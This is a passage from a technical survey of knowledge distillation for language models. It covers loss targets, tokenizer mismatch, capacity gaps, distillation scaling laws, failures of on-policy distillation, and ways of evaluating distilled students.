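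| What the trainer does | A | B | C | The other 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full distribution | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 each |
| Rescales the teacher's list to sum to 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Rescales both models' lists | 5 parts | 2 parts | 1 part | Any amount |
| Adds one category for the rest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 in total, divided in any way |
| Samples tokens from the teacher | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 each |

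Rescaling only the teacher's list teaches the student to be more certain than the teacher and to rule out 200 acceptable tokens. More training doesn't correct this, because the target is wrong. Rescaling both lists avoids that error but doesn't limit the probability the student gives to other tokens. A student with 0.05 on A, 0.02 on B, 0.01 on C and 0.92 on nonsense tokens would have a loss of zero. Adding a category for all the other tokens sets a target for their total probability, though the student could still put all 0.2 on one bad token.

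Sampling has no such bias. One in five sampled tokens comes from outside the top three, so the average target over many samples approaches the teacher's full distribution. But a single sample is very noisy because it gives one token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Saving 50 samples per position and using their frequencies as the target reduces the noise. With one sample at each position of a teacher-written response, the method is SeqKD.

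*The Distributional View of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) rescales the teacher's and student's probabilities so they sum to 1 over a shared list of tokens, which it selects by averaging teacher probabilities. Zucchet and Linderman point out that this kind of rescaling fails when the list has only one token, because both models then give that token a probability of 1, so the loss is always zero and the student learns nothing.

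They also tested how the list affected entropy by self-distilling Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student whose prompt includes extra feedback on the task. Shorter lists of the student's most likely tokens gave the student higher entropy when an extra category covered the remaining tokens, but list length made little difference with rescaling. The toy model had behaved the same way early in training. As long as entropy didn't collapse, these and the other settings they varied changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

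A short list can be enough in pretraining. In the test with the 546-million-parameter student, truncation alone worsened predictions, but 128 tokens per position matched the full distribution when training also included the ordinary next-token loss. That loss probably helps because the real next token sometimes falls outside the list, which gives the student information about the missing tail.

Sampling needs more care with reverse KL, because the tokens come from the student. One sampled token y gives an estimate of the loss, log (q(y) / p(y)), but differentiating that estimate directly doesn't give a useful gradient. The teacher's probability p(y) doesn't depend on the student's weights, so it drops out and leaves only the gradient of log q(y). If the student gives two tokens equal probability, each update lowers the probability of the sampled token, and the updates cancel on average whatever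 the teacher's probabilities are. The correct estimate multiplies the gradient of log q(y) by the log ratio, which lowers the probability of tokens that the student rates as more likely than the teacher does and raises it for those the student rates as less likely. MiniLLM's policy gradient uses the same rule but also counts the effect on later tokens.

It is uncertain how much a student gains from the teacher's full probabilities rather than single tokens. In Ko and colleagues' DistiLLM-2 experiments, supervised KD and SeqKD scored within a point of each other for all three students. Luong and Chen's explanation for the weakness of forward KL at T = 1 could apply here too. If the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token, its full distribution adds little to a single sample.

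### Teachers and students with different tokenizers

Supervised KD also requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens. Suppose the teacher's tokenizer splits "1234" into "12" and "34", while the student's splits it into "123" and "4". After "12", the teacher has a distribution over the next token, but the student has no matching position. A trainer also can't look up the teacher's probability for "123", because it is spread over every sequence of teacher tokens that begins with those digits, such as "12" followed by "3", "34" or "35". Even where the positions match, the KL between the two distributions is undefined if the vocabularies contain different tokens. Zhao and colleagues used only Qwen3 models to avoid this problem.

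SeqKD doesn't require the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, because the teacher's output is passed on as plain text, which the student's tokenizer then splits. This is one reason SeqKD remains common despite its weaker results in several comparisons.

A trainer with access to the teacher's probabilities can recover part of the lost information. In the example, both tokenizations have a boundary before "1" and after "4". Multiplying the token probabilities between these boundaries gives the probability of each model's tokenization of "1234", and the student can learn to match the teacher's probability. But this gives only one number per stretch of text, whereas supervised KD gives a whole distribution at every token.

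## Experiments that vary the teacher and the student's starting point

A stronger teacher sometimes produces a weaker student, a problem researchers call a capacity gap. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trace the finding back to image classifiers. Cho and Hariharan reported in 2019 that distillation can hurt a student whose teacher is much more capable, and in 2020 Mirzadeh and collaborators proposed bridging the gap with a "teacher assistant" of intermediate size. A capacity gap in language models is therefore not by itself evidence that distillation works differently for text generators.

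### Confident teachers

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation for Autoregressive Language Models*, found that with ordinary supervised KD, the student's answers got worse when the teacher was too large. They tested decoder-only models that follow instructions, using the 125-million-parameter OPT model as the student and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters as teachers.

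To find out why, they split the forward KL at each position into one part for the target token and one for all other tokens, much as diversity-aware reverse KL later did for the other direction:

KL(p || q) = KL(p_target || q_target) + (1 − p(target)) × KL(p_rest || q_rest)

The target is the next token in the training text, and the weight on the second part is the total probability the teacher gives to all other tokens. If a small teacher gives the target 0.70 and a large one gives it 0.98, the weight falls from 0.30 to 0.02, so the student learns much less about the alternatives from the large teacher. Larger OPT models tended to have weights closer to zero in a test on about 10,000 tokens.

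Zhong and colleagues then trained students on each part alone and on both parts without the weight. GPT-3.5 rated the students' answers, and the scores are those ratings as percentages of its ratings for the reference answers.

| Loss | 350M teacher | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part only | 49.2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| Second part only | 54.0 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Both, no weight | 53.0 | 57.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
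| Both, no weight, hard tokens only | 53.3 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| Both, no weight, easy tokens only | 45.6 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |

"Hard" tokens are the half of each batch's tokens for which the teacher gives the target the lowest probability. On the easy half, removing the first part raised the score of the largest teacher's student from 44.7 to 60.0. Zhong and colleagues' method therefore drops the first part for easy tokens and keeps both parts for hard tokens. This raised the average scores of existing distillation methods by up to 3 points.

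Without the weight, larger teachers generally produced better students. Much of the capacity gap in this experiment therefore came from how forward KL treats a confident teacher, and a better loss could remove that part of the gap. The names "easy" and "hard" are less convincing because they describe the teacher's uncertainty, which can also be high when several continuations are equally good.

### A scaling law for distillation

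Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the gap in pretraining, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. Their law predicts the student's loss on held-out text, L_S, from four quantities:

- N_S, the student's number of parameters
- D_S, the number of tokens in its distillation run
- L_T, the teacher's own loss on held-out text
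- L₀, the loss that the same student would reach on the same number of tokens without a teacher

The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T. Everything after the plus sign measures how far the student falls short of imitating its teacher. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

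If a better teacher lowers L_T by 0.10 and raises the shortfall by 0.05, the student's loss falls by 0.05. If the next improvement of 0.10 raises the shortfall by 0.13, the student's loss rises by 0.03. The student's loss plotted against the teacher's quality is U-shaped. The ratio of L_T to L₀ determines where the curve changes, so a teacher the same size as the student can be too strong for it if the teacher trained for much longer.

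The law predicted losses to within about 1%. Busbridge and colleagues also reproduced the capacity gap in kernel regression, a classical statistical method, and in a simple neural network on synthetic data. Neither generates text, so the gap must have a cause unrelated to text generation.

Whether distillation is worth its cost depends on what the trainer has to pay for. If F(N) is the cost of running a model with N parameters on one token, training costs about three times as much per token, and the total is

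compute = 3F(N_S) × D_S + F(N_T) × D_S + 3F(N_T) × D_T

The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher on D_T tokens. For a teacher six times the student's size, the second term is about twice the first. Someone who already has the teacher can ignore the third term, and someone who also reuses the teacher's saved outputs for many students can nearly ignore the second.

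In that best case, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size, after which ordinary pretraining catches up. If the trainer must first train a teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary pretraining always gives the lower loss. Busbridge and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because training through a second model should not beat minimizing the loss directly.

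### Teachers weaker than their students

The teacher can also be worse than the student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four model sizes and six amounts of training text. They distilled each teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens, using a loss that combined forward KL with ordinary next-token prediction. The table shows how much some of these teachers improved the student over ordinary pretraining. Negative numbers mean the student did worse.

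| Teacher | Perplexity, same kind of text | Perplexity, other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 30B tokens | −1.2% | −0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300B tokens | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 8B, 30B tokens | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 8B, 100B tokens | 4.2% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| 8B, 300B tokens | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

A teacher with the same size and training budget as the student improved the student on all three measures. Weak teachers worked best with a low weight on the teacher loss, usually 0.2, so that training on the real text could correct their errors. Even an 8-billion-parameter student predicted unfamiliar kinds of text 1.4% better with a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher, but it predicted the kind it was trained on 3.2% worse.

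The benchmark gains are smaller than they look. The student's average accuracy without a teacher was 40.1%, so a relative improvement of 1.3% is only about half a percentage point. Lu and Liu also reported the best result from six loss weights for each kind of test, while ordinary pretraining had only one run. The perplexity results are more reliable because they change smoothly from one teacher to the next.

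Lu and Liu's results agree with the scaling law on text like the training data. When the teacher loss had a high weight, L_T alone predicted the student's improvement, whatever the teacher's size. L_T did not predict perplexity on other text or benchmark accuracy, so a developer who chooses a teacher by its loss may end up with a poor one.

### Bad advice on the student's own text

In classifier distillation, the teacher only has to label inputs from a dataset. In on-policy distillation, it must predict what should follow text that the student has written, however bad that text is. Training on this text removes the mismatch between the prefixes the student sees in training and those it produces at inference, but the teacher's predictions must still be right at each prefix, and the student must be able to learn from them. DAgger assumes that the teacher's predictions are good.

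Many recent implementations of on-policy reverse KL score each sampled token by log (p / q), as MiniLLM does, but ignore the scores of later tokens when computing that token's update.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found that these scores can fail to discourage repetition. When their student got stuck in a loop, the teacher also gave the repeated tokens a high probability, because continuing a pattern is usually the best prediction. Adding MiniLLM's long-range gradient might not help, since a loop adds almost nothing to the later loss when both models assign it similar probabilities. Fu and colleagues also show that the worst-case variance of the gradient grows with the fourth power of response length when each token's update includes all later scores, and with the square when it includes only that token's score.

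The teacher's guidance also gets worse as responses get longer. Li and colleagues took student solutions of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 it was only 2 points higher. Some of this decline is inevitable, because less of the solution remains to be fixed. In a more direct test, they trained the same student with six limits on response length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while at 10,000 and 15,000 training became unstable late in the run. With the longest limit, the student's entropy rose first at the end of its responses and then progressively earlier in them.

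In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) checked how often the teacher's scores favor a wrong answer. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and compared right and wrong responses to the same prompt. On two sets of math problems, Qwen3 teachers scored the wrong response higher for 35–39% of prompts. On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, an 8-billion-parameter teacher did so for 60% of prompts and a 32-billion-parameter one for 66%. These comparisons sum the scores of all tokens, which favors short responses, as in MiniLLM without length normalization. Li and colleagues instead averaged the scores over tokens, and in their math experiments a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one about 75% of the time.

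In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked at a case that failed badly, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. A "base" model has had no training in following instructions. Before distillation, they sorted the student's responses into ten groups by the teacher's average score. The highest group had the longest and most repetitive responses, and almost none of them were correct. Distillation then made such responses more common:

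| Model | Accuracy | Reached the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher almost never writes this kind of text, yet gives it high scores when the student writes it. The quality of a teacher's own answers is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its scores.

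### Advice the student can't learn

Even a teacher's correct predictions may have almost no effect on the student. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9, the student gives it one in a million, and both models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The forward-KL gradient for that token's logit is −0.9. The reverse-KL gradient is about −0.000016 because it includes the student's probability as a factor. With sampled tokens, the student would also have to generate the token before the teacher could score it, which would happen about once in a million tries.

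In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The student ends its responses with an end-of-text marker, while the teacher uses an end-of-message marker. Training taught the student not to use its own marker, but the student almost never sampled the teacher's marker and so couldn't learn it. As a result, it kept writing until it reached the length limit. The team isolated the cause with two controls, treating the two markers as the same token in the first and ignoring the gradient wherever the student sampled an end marker in the second.

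| Training | Responses at the length limit | Length in validation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 7,234 tokens |
| Markers treated as the same | 25% | 3,939 tokens |
| No gradient at end markers | 25% | 3,761 tokens |

In all three runs, the teacher gave about 99% of its probability to tokens that were among the 16 most likely for both models. Once the student was repeating itself, the teacher tended to continue the repetition too, so high agreement at each token can hide a complete failure.

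Most mismatches do far less harm than one on the end marker, because every response needs an end marker. Zhang and colleagues also set the teacher's log probability for an ordinary token, such as "The" or "So", to −10 whenever the student sampled it. The student switched to alternatives and lost only a little accuracy.

The same problem may explain part of what Cui and colleagues and Li and colleagues observed. In Cui and colleagues' failed run, the teacher and student probably had different end markers too. A response that stopped would then receive a very low score on its last token, while one that ran into the length limit would not. Li and colleagues trained the same base student with two teachers of similar accuracy. The teacher that worked better was a 4-billion-parameter base model after reinforcement learning on math, and the other was the ordinary Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues attribute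 the difference to "thinking patterns", because the first teacher's likely tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start. But that teacher probably also kept the student's end marker, and it had trained on the same math problems that Li and colleagues used for distillation.

With a different pair of models, Fu and colleagues raised their student's average on five math tests from 36.4% to 40.7% by ignoring problematic special tokens. More than three of those 4.3 points came from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems, where the student solved eight instead of three. They also compared the two models over the teacher's most likely tokens instead of the single sampled one, which gave 41.7% while treating special tokens like any others. However, when Zhang and colleagues computed reverse KL over 16 tokens per position, the share of responses at the length limit still rose from 14%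 to 100%. Using more tokens makes the estimate less noisy, but it doesn't remove the factor that prevents rare tokens from becoming more likely.

### A stronger teacher with nothing to add

Li and colleagues' most informative experiments use models without an obvious formatting problem. DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the same reasoning data. JustRL-1.5B is the smaller model after further reinforcement learning, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B is the larger one after further reinforcement learning.

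| Student | Teacher | Result of on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No improvement |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Closed over 80% of the gap to the teacher |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Clear improvement |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Fell to its level before reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Fell to about the same level |

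R1-Distill-7B scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, but distilling from it didn't improve the smaller R1-Distill model and made JustRL-1.5B worse. A capacity gap can't explain this, because Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is the same size but has had further training, was an effective teacher. Li and colleagues conclude that the two R1-Distill models make nearly the same predictions on the student's text, and that the larger one gets better results without providing anything new for the student to learn. A teacher needs abilities that the student's earlier training didn't cover.

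That conclusion fits the table well, but it applies to models that have already finished learning from their data. In pretraining, Lu and Liu's student did benefit from a teacher with the same architecture, trained on the same amount of text. What happens at the token level is also unclear. R1-Distill-7B's scores separated right from wrong responses as well as JustRL-1.5B's did, so the failed run had useful information overall. Li and colleagues suspect that the updates from different tokens partly cancel, but they did not test this.

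Zhang and colleagues measured how tokens affect each other. Since all positions share the same weights, an update for one token changes the probabilities of others. When they updated a single position, the sampled token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its score. In real training it did so only about half the time. One end-of-text marker accounted for 32% of the total influence among 200 positions. But tokens interfered in every pair of models they examined, so interference alone can't explain why some pairs succeed and others fail.

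### Starting with the teacher's text

The most consistent remedy is to train the student on fixed text before on-policy distillation. GKD's students were already fine-tuned for their tasks when on-policy training began. Li and colleagues tested the idea on a difficult pair, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. They fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses (SeqKD), then trained it on-policy with about 30,000 prompts. This student was more accurate throughout on-policy training than one that skipped the first stage, and its likely tokens overlapped more with the teacher's from the start. It also had much more training in total, so the comparison doesn't show that adding the first stage is the best use of a given amount of compute.

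For the same pair, Cui and colleagues compared this approach with a simpler one, which leaves out of the loss every response that reaches the length limit:

| Training | Average accuracy on four math contests |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| On-policy | 10.2% |
| On-policy, without responses at the limit | 13.2% |
| On-policy, from Li and colleagues' fine-tuned student | 16.4% |

Dropping the long responses let the student recover from collapse, even though only about 10% of its responses then counted toward the loss. A larger teacher barely helped. On-policy training without either remedy reached 10.4% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 10.5% with a 30-billion-parameter one.

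Fine-tuning the student first makes it more likely to sample the tokens the teacher prefers, so it can learn from the teacher's scores for them. Fine-tuning may also account for most of the student's improvement. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three students on 400,000 responses from an existing reasoning dataset, then distilled Qwen3-8B into them. Their method uses reverse KL at most positions but switches to forward KL where the student gives the teacher's likely tokens too little probability.

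| Student | Fine-tuning only | Then on-policy reverse KL | Then Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 20.1% | 20.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 47.0% | 50.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 52.9% | 58.1% | 59.7% |

Ordinary on-policy training added between 1 and 5 points but reduced variety in the two smaller students. For the 4-billion-parameter student, the estimated chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell from 71.5% to 67.2%. The mixed method recovered about half of that loss. In a run with the smallest base model, the mixed method used forward KL at only about 7% of positions by the end of training. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter base model, using forward KL at every position did not improve on the mixed method. Forward KL seems most useful where the student would otherwise never try the teacher's token.

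Cui and colleagues found a related limit in two successful runs. The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, and the teachers were two versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But after extra sampling and a manual check of the solutions, neither distilled student had solved a problem that the original student couldn't also solve in up to 1,024 attempts. On-policy distillation had only made correct solutions more frequent on problems the student could already solve. If a student never generates a certain approach, the teacher can't score it, so the student probably has to learn it from text produced by another source.

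## Evaluation studies that test students by more than one measure

A developer can learn most of what they need to know about a classifier from its accuracy on a representative test set. However, accuracy does not measure calibration, which matters to anyone who acts on the classifier's confidence.

Text generators have no equally direct measure. The closest equivalent is the probability a model assigns to held-out text, but *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains that a model can score well on this measure and produce poor samples, or score badly and produce good ones. For example, a lookup table of training examples produces convincing output but assigns almost no probability to new examples. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes the opposite case, in which a model produces noise 99% of the time but still scores well.

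Suppose a text generator writes like a good model 1% of the time and otherwise writes nonsense. Its probability for any response is at least a hundredth of the good model's, so its total loss on that response is higher by at most log 100, or 4.6. For a 500-token response, that is at most 0.009 per token, which is less than the 0.014 improvement from the best hidden-state loss in the Minitron experiments.

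### Students that copied ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They used SeqKD with black-box access, training on responses that people had already posted online. They collected about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 responses from a research dataset and 10,000 from public chat channels. The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion.

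In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and the factual questions of Natural Questions, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. More training data changed neither result much, while a larger base model improved both.

Gudibande and colleagues explain the mismatch by style. They compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's and used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a reference point:

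| Measure | LLaMA | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

When the best student was asked to compare two reinforcement-learning algorithms, it wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was wrong. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so the GPT-4 scores in later distillation papers may also reward style.

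The team also had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, and trained students on those alone:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitating a teacher on one task is far more feasible than imitating it in general. However, 6,000 questions can hardly cover the facts in the test. The test accepts only exact matches, so much of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a few words, and the conversational data may have lowered scores for the same reason. The researchers suspect a conflict between conversational training and the benchmarks, and describe fine-tuning as a way to extract knowledge a model already has.

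The study shows that training a student on tens of thousands of responses with SeqKD can transfer the teacher's way of answering without the knowledge behind it. No student learned from human-written responses or from the teacher's probabilities, so the study doesn't show that SeqKD is worse than those alternatives. The training set was also roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus.

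Song and Zheng cite the study for the narrower point that closely imitating a teacher's style can leave a gap in competence. In reasoning tasks, style and competence are harder to separate. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 resembled its teacher in how often it used logical connectors and humanlike expressions. If a style consists of writing out and connecting the steps of an argument, copying it can improve the answer, which fits the success of DeepSeek-R1's distilled models.

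Students can also pick up traits that a benchmark doesn't test. Gudibande and colleagues' students became less toxic, like ChatGPT. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that distillation can shift a student's behavior. Its teachers differed in their willingness to accept harmful requests, but the training data contained only correct answers to science and math questions, with no harmful requests or refusals.

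A teacher's own quality is also a poor guide to its students' quality. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a reasoning model scored 88.6 for its own summaries, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 68.8. But on short articles, 55% of the summaries by the reasoning model's students were faithful to the source, compared with 74% for the other model's students. Only 22 articles were short, and the difference over all articles was not statistically significant.

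### Choosing an answer and writing one

Researchers can score a multiple-choice benchmark in two ways. In likelihood scoring, the model computes a probability for each candidate answer, and the most probable one counts as its choice. In generation scoring, the model writes a response and a program extracts the answer. Suppose a student gives the right answer a probability of 0.2%, each of three wrong answers 0.1%, and text that doesn't answer the question 99.5%. Likelihood scoring counts this as correct, although the student would almost never write the right answer.

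Kostelec, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Perplexity Lies*, compared the two for QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, a student distilled from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The student is about as large as its teacher but uses recurrence instead of attention, so it needs less computation to process long texts.

| Benchmark | Teacher, likelihood | Student, likelihood | Teacher, generation | Student, generation |
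|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.5% | 81.4% | 91.9% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.0% | 56.3% | 87.7% | 62.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.5% | 79.0% | 82.3% | 49.9% |
| WinoGrande | 71.4% | 71.1% | 66.2% | 57.5% |

The average gap between teacher and student was 0.2 points with likelihood scoring and 20.8 with generation. On GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution, the teacher scored 90.2% and the student 17.4%.

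Part of the difference may come from how each test presents the task. The teacher's score on ARC-Challenge was more than 30 points higher when it generated its answers, so the two versions are probably not equally hard. Formatting also affects scores. One of the students that Kostelec and colleagues trained themselves scored 24.7% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. Many of its responses must have lacked a usable answer, which is still a failure for the user but a different one from choosing the wrong option.

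For their own students, the team kept 7 of the 28 attention layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and replaced the rest with a cheaper mechanism. After several stages of distillation, they trained some students with supervised KD and others with SFT on the same dataset, which includes responses written by Qwen3 models. SFT on such text is close to SeqKD. These are the results after 500 million tokens, with the loss computed only on the responses:

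| Model | HellaSwag, likelihood | HellaSwag, generation | ARC-Challenge, likelihood | ARC-Challenge, generation | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.1% | 23.7% | 31.6% | 38.6% | 1.2% |
| Supervised KD | 45.0% | 33.9% | 31.1% | 50.0% | 21.9% |
| Teacher | 47.3% | 39.0% | 34.2% | 55.0% | 35.3% |

On both multiple-choice tests, SFT did slightly better under likelihood scoring, but supervised KD led by more than 10 points when the student generated its answers. Random sampling doesn't explain the reversal, because supervised KD also led by 8 to 11 points with greedy decoding. Supervised KD did much better here than in the DistiLLM-2 experiments, where it scored within a point of SeqKD. A likely reason is that this student inherited most of its weights from a teacher of the same size, so it could match the teacher's probabilities more closely than a much smaller student could.

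In another comparison, freezing the remaining attention layers during instruction training improved generation scores by an average of 5.2 points but likelihood scores by only about half a point. This weakens the negative findings on hidden-layer matching in decoders, because most of them come from tests on supplied text, and students that tie on such a test may still write answers of different quality. But Kostelec and colleagues changed the student's architecture instead of its size, and both kinds of scoring ranked their architectures in broadly the same order. How far the two kinds of score diverge for an ordinary small transformer has not yet been measured.

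### Accuracy and agreement with the teacher

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Six were in math, eight in commonsense reasoning, and five were the instruction-following sets from MiniLLM. The table shows average math accuracy and average ROUGE-L on instructions for Qwen2.5 students with a 14-billion-parameter teacher:

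| Student | Math: SFT | SeqKD | Reverse KL | GKD | Instructions: SFT | SeqKD | Reverse KL | GKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% | 60.9% | 22 | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5B | 67.5% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 25 | 24 | 34 | 32 |
| 3B | 71.5% | 73.6% | 76.5% | 75.9% | 27 | 26 | 33 | 33 |
| 7B | 77.8% | 77.2% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 28 | 27 | 36 | 35 |

SeqKD improved the three smaller students' math scores, but it never beat SFT on instruction following. The latter repeats MiniLLM's result with newer models and the same training data. The other two methods' instruction scores look too high. The teacher scored only 30, which a student with one twenty-eighth of its parameters matched and the larger students exceeded. ROUGE-L probably measures something other than quality here. As in MiniLLM, sampling at a temperature of 1 may also have favored reverse KL.

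Ramesh and colleagues then measured how closely students followed their teachers. Agreement is the share of questions on which student and teacher give the same final answer, and fidelity is the BLEU overlap between their written reasoning. Distillation generally raised both measures. For the 0.5-billion-parameter student, agreement with the largest teacher on the arithmetic test MultiArith rose from 73.7% to 84.7%, and fidelity on GSM8K rose from 47.3% to 51.4%.

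Yet the best-performing students did not score higher on either measure. Across the six math tasks, the correlation of performance with agreement ranged from −0.63 to −0.09, and with fidelity from −0.25 to 0.01. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that distillation can improve a student's results without passing on the teacher's way of reasoning.

The reported correlation of −0.63 with agreement probably refers to how much each student improved rather than its final accuracy. On MultiArith, the teacher and its 7-billion-parameter reverse-KL student were right 96.2% and 97.2% of the time, so they must have agreed on at least 93% of the questions. When accuracy and agreement are both that high, they have to rise together. Small students started lowest and improved most, so their size alone could produce a negative correlation.

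Another weakness of fidelity is that it uses BLEU, which compares wording. In one example, a student followed its teacher's steps but miscalculated 28 × 4 as 56, and its fidelity was 0.79. In another, the student subtracted 185 from 310, while the teacher wrote 185 + x = 310 and solved for x. Both did the same calculation and got 125, but the fidelity was 0.13. Low fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a student reasons differently from its teacher.

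### Repeated attempts and copying from the prompt

How well a student does may also depend on how many attempts it gets. If one student always solves the same 10 of 100 problems and another has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, both average 10% with one attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, the first still solves 10% and the second solves about 81%. The second student is more useful if a program can check the answers.

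Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, found that supervised KD can produce this kind of student. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the teacher. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and in 16:

| Training | GSM8K, 1 | GSM8K, 16 | MATH500, 1 | MATH500, 16 | MBPP (programming), 1 | MBPP, 16 |
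|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3.0% | 23.4% | 1.0% | 10.8% | 7.9% | 31.6% |
| Teacher loss weighted 0.5 | 2.2% | 26.0% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 12.8% | 41.0% |
| Teacher loss weighted 0.9 | 3.1% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 13.6% | 40.9% |
| No teacher, twice the text | 4.4% | 27.0% | 2.4% | 16.3% | 11.9% | 39.6% |

Given 16 attempts, the student with the higher teacher weight did at least as well as a model trained on twice as much text. The single-attempt math scores are too low to rank the models, since 1% of MATH500 is five problems. Cha and Cho found that students lose variety when they train on text sampled from a selective teacher. Goyal and colleagues attribute their different result to using the teacher's full probabilities, because it is hard to sample varied training text from a teacher. So a student's variety depends on what it receives from the teacher, and SeqKD and supervised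 KD may affect it in opposite ways.

In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter teacher and its students trained on the same trillion tokens, so the teacher had seen no additional text. Distillation still helped on most ordinary benchmarks, but the distilled student did worse than one trained without distillation at finding a fact hidden in a long text and at answering from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. Both tasks test in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt. Goyal and colleagues trace the problem to induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it.

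They explain both results with a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. The model is a table with one row of next-token probabilities for each token in the vocabulary. A student without a teacher estimates each row by counting which tokens come next. If a token has p possible successors and appears n times, the absolute errors in its row add up to at most √(p/n) on average. Reducing this total error to ε therefore takes up to about p/ε² appearances. A student that sees the teacher's probabilities can copy the whole row after one appearance.

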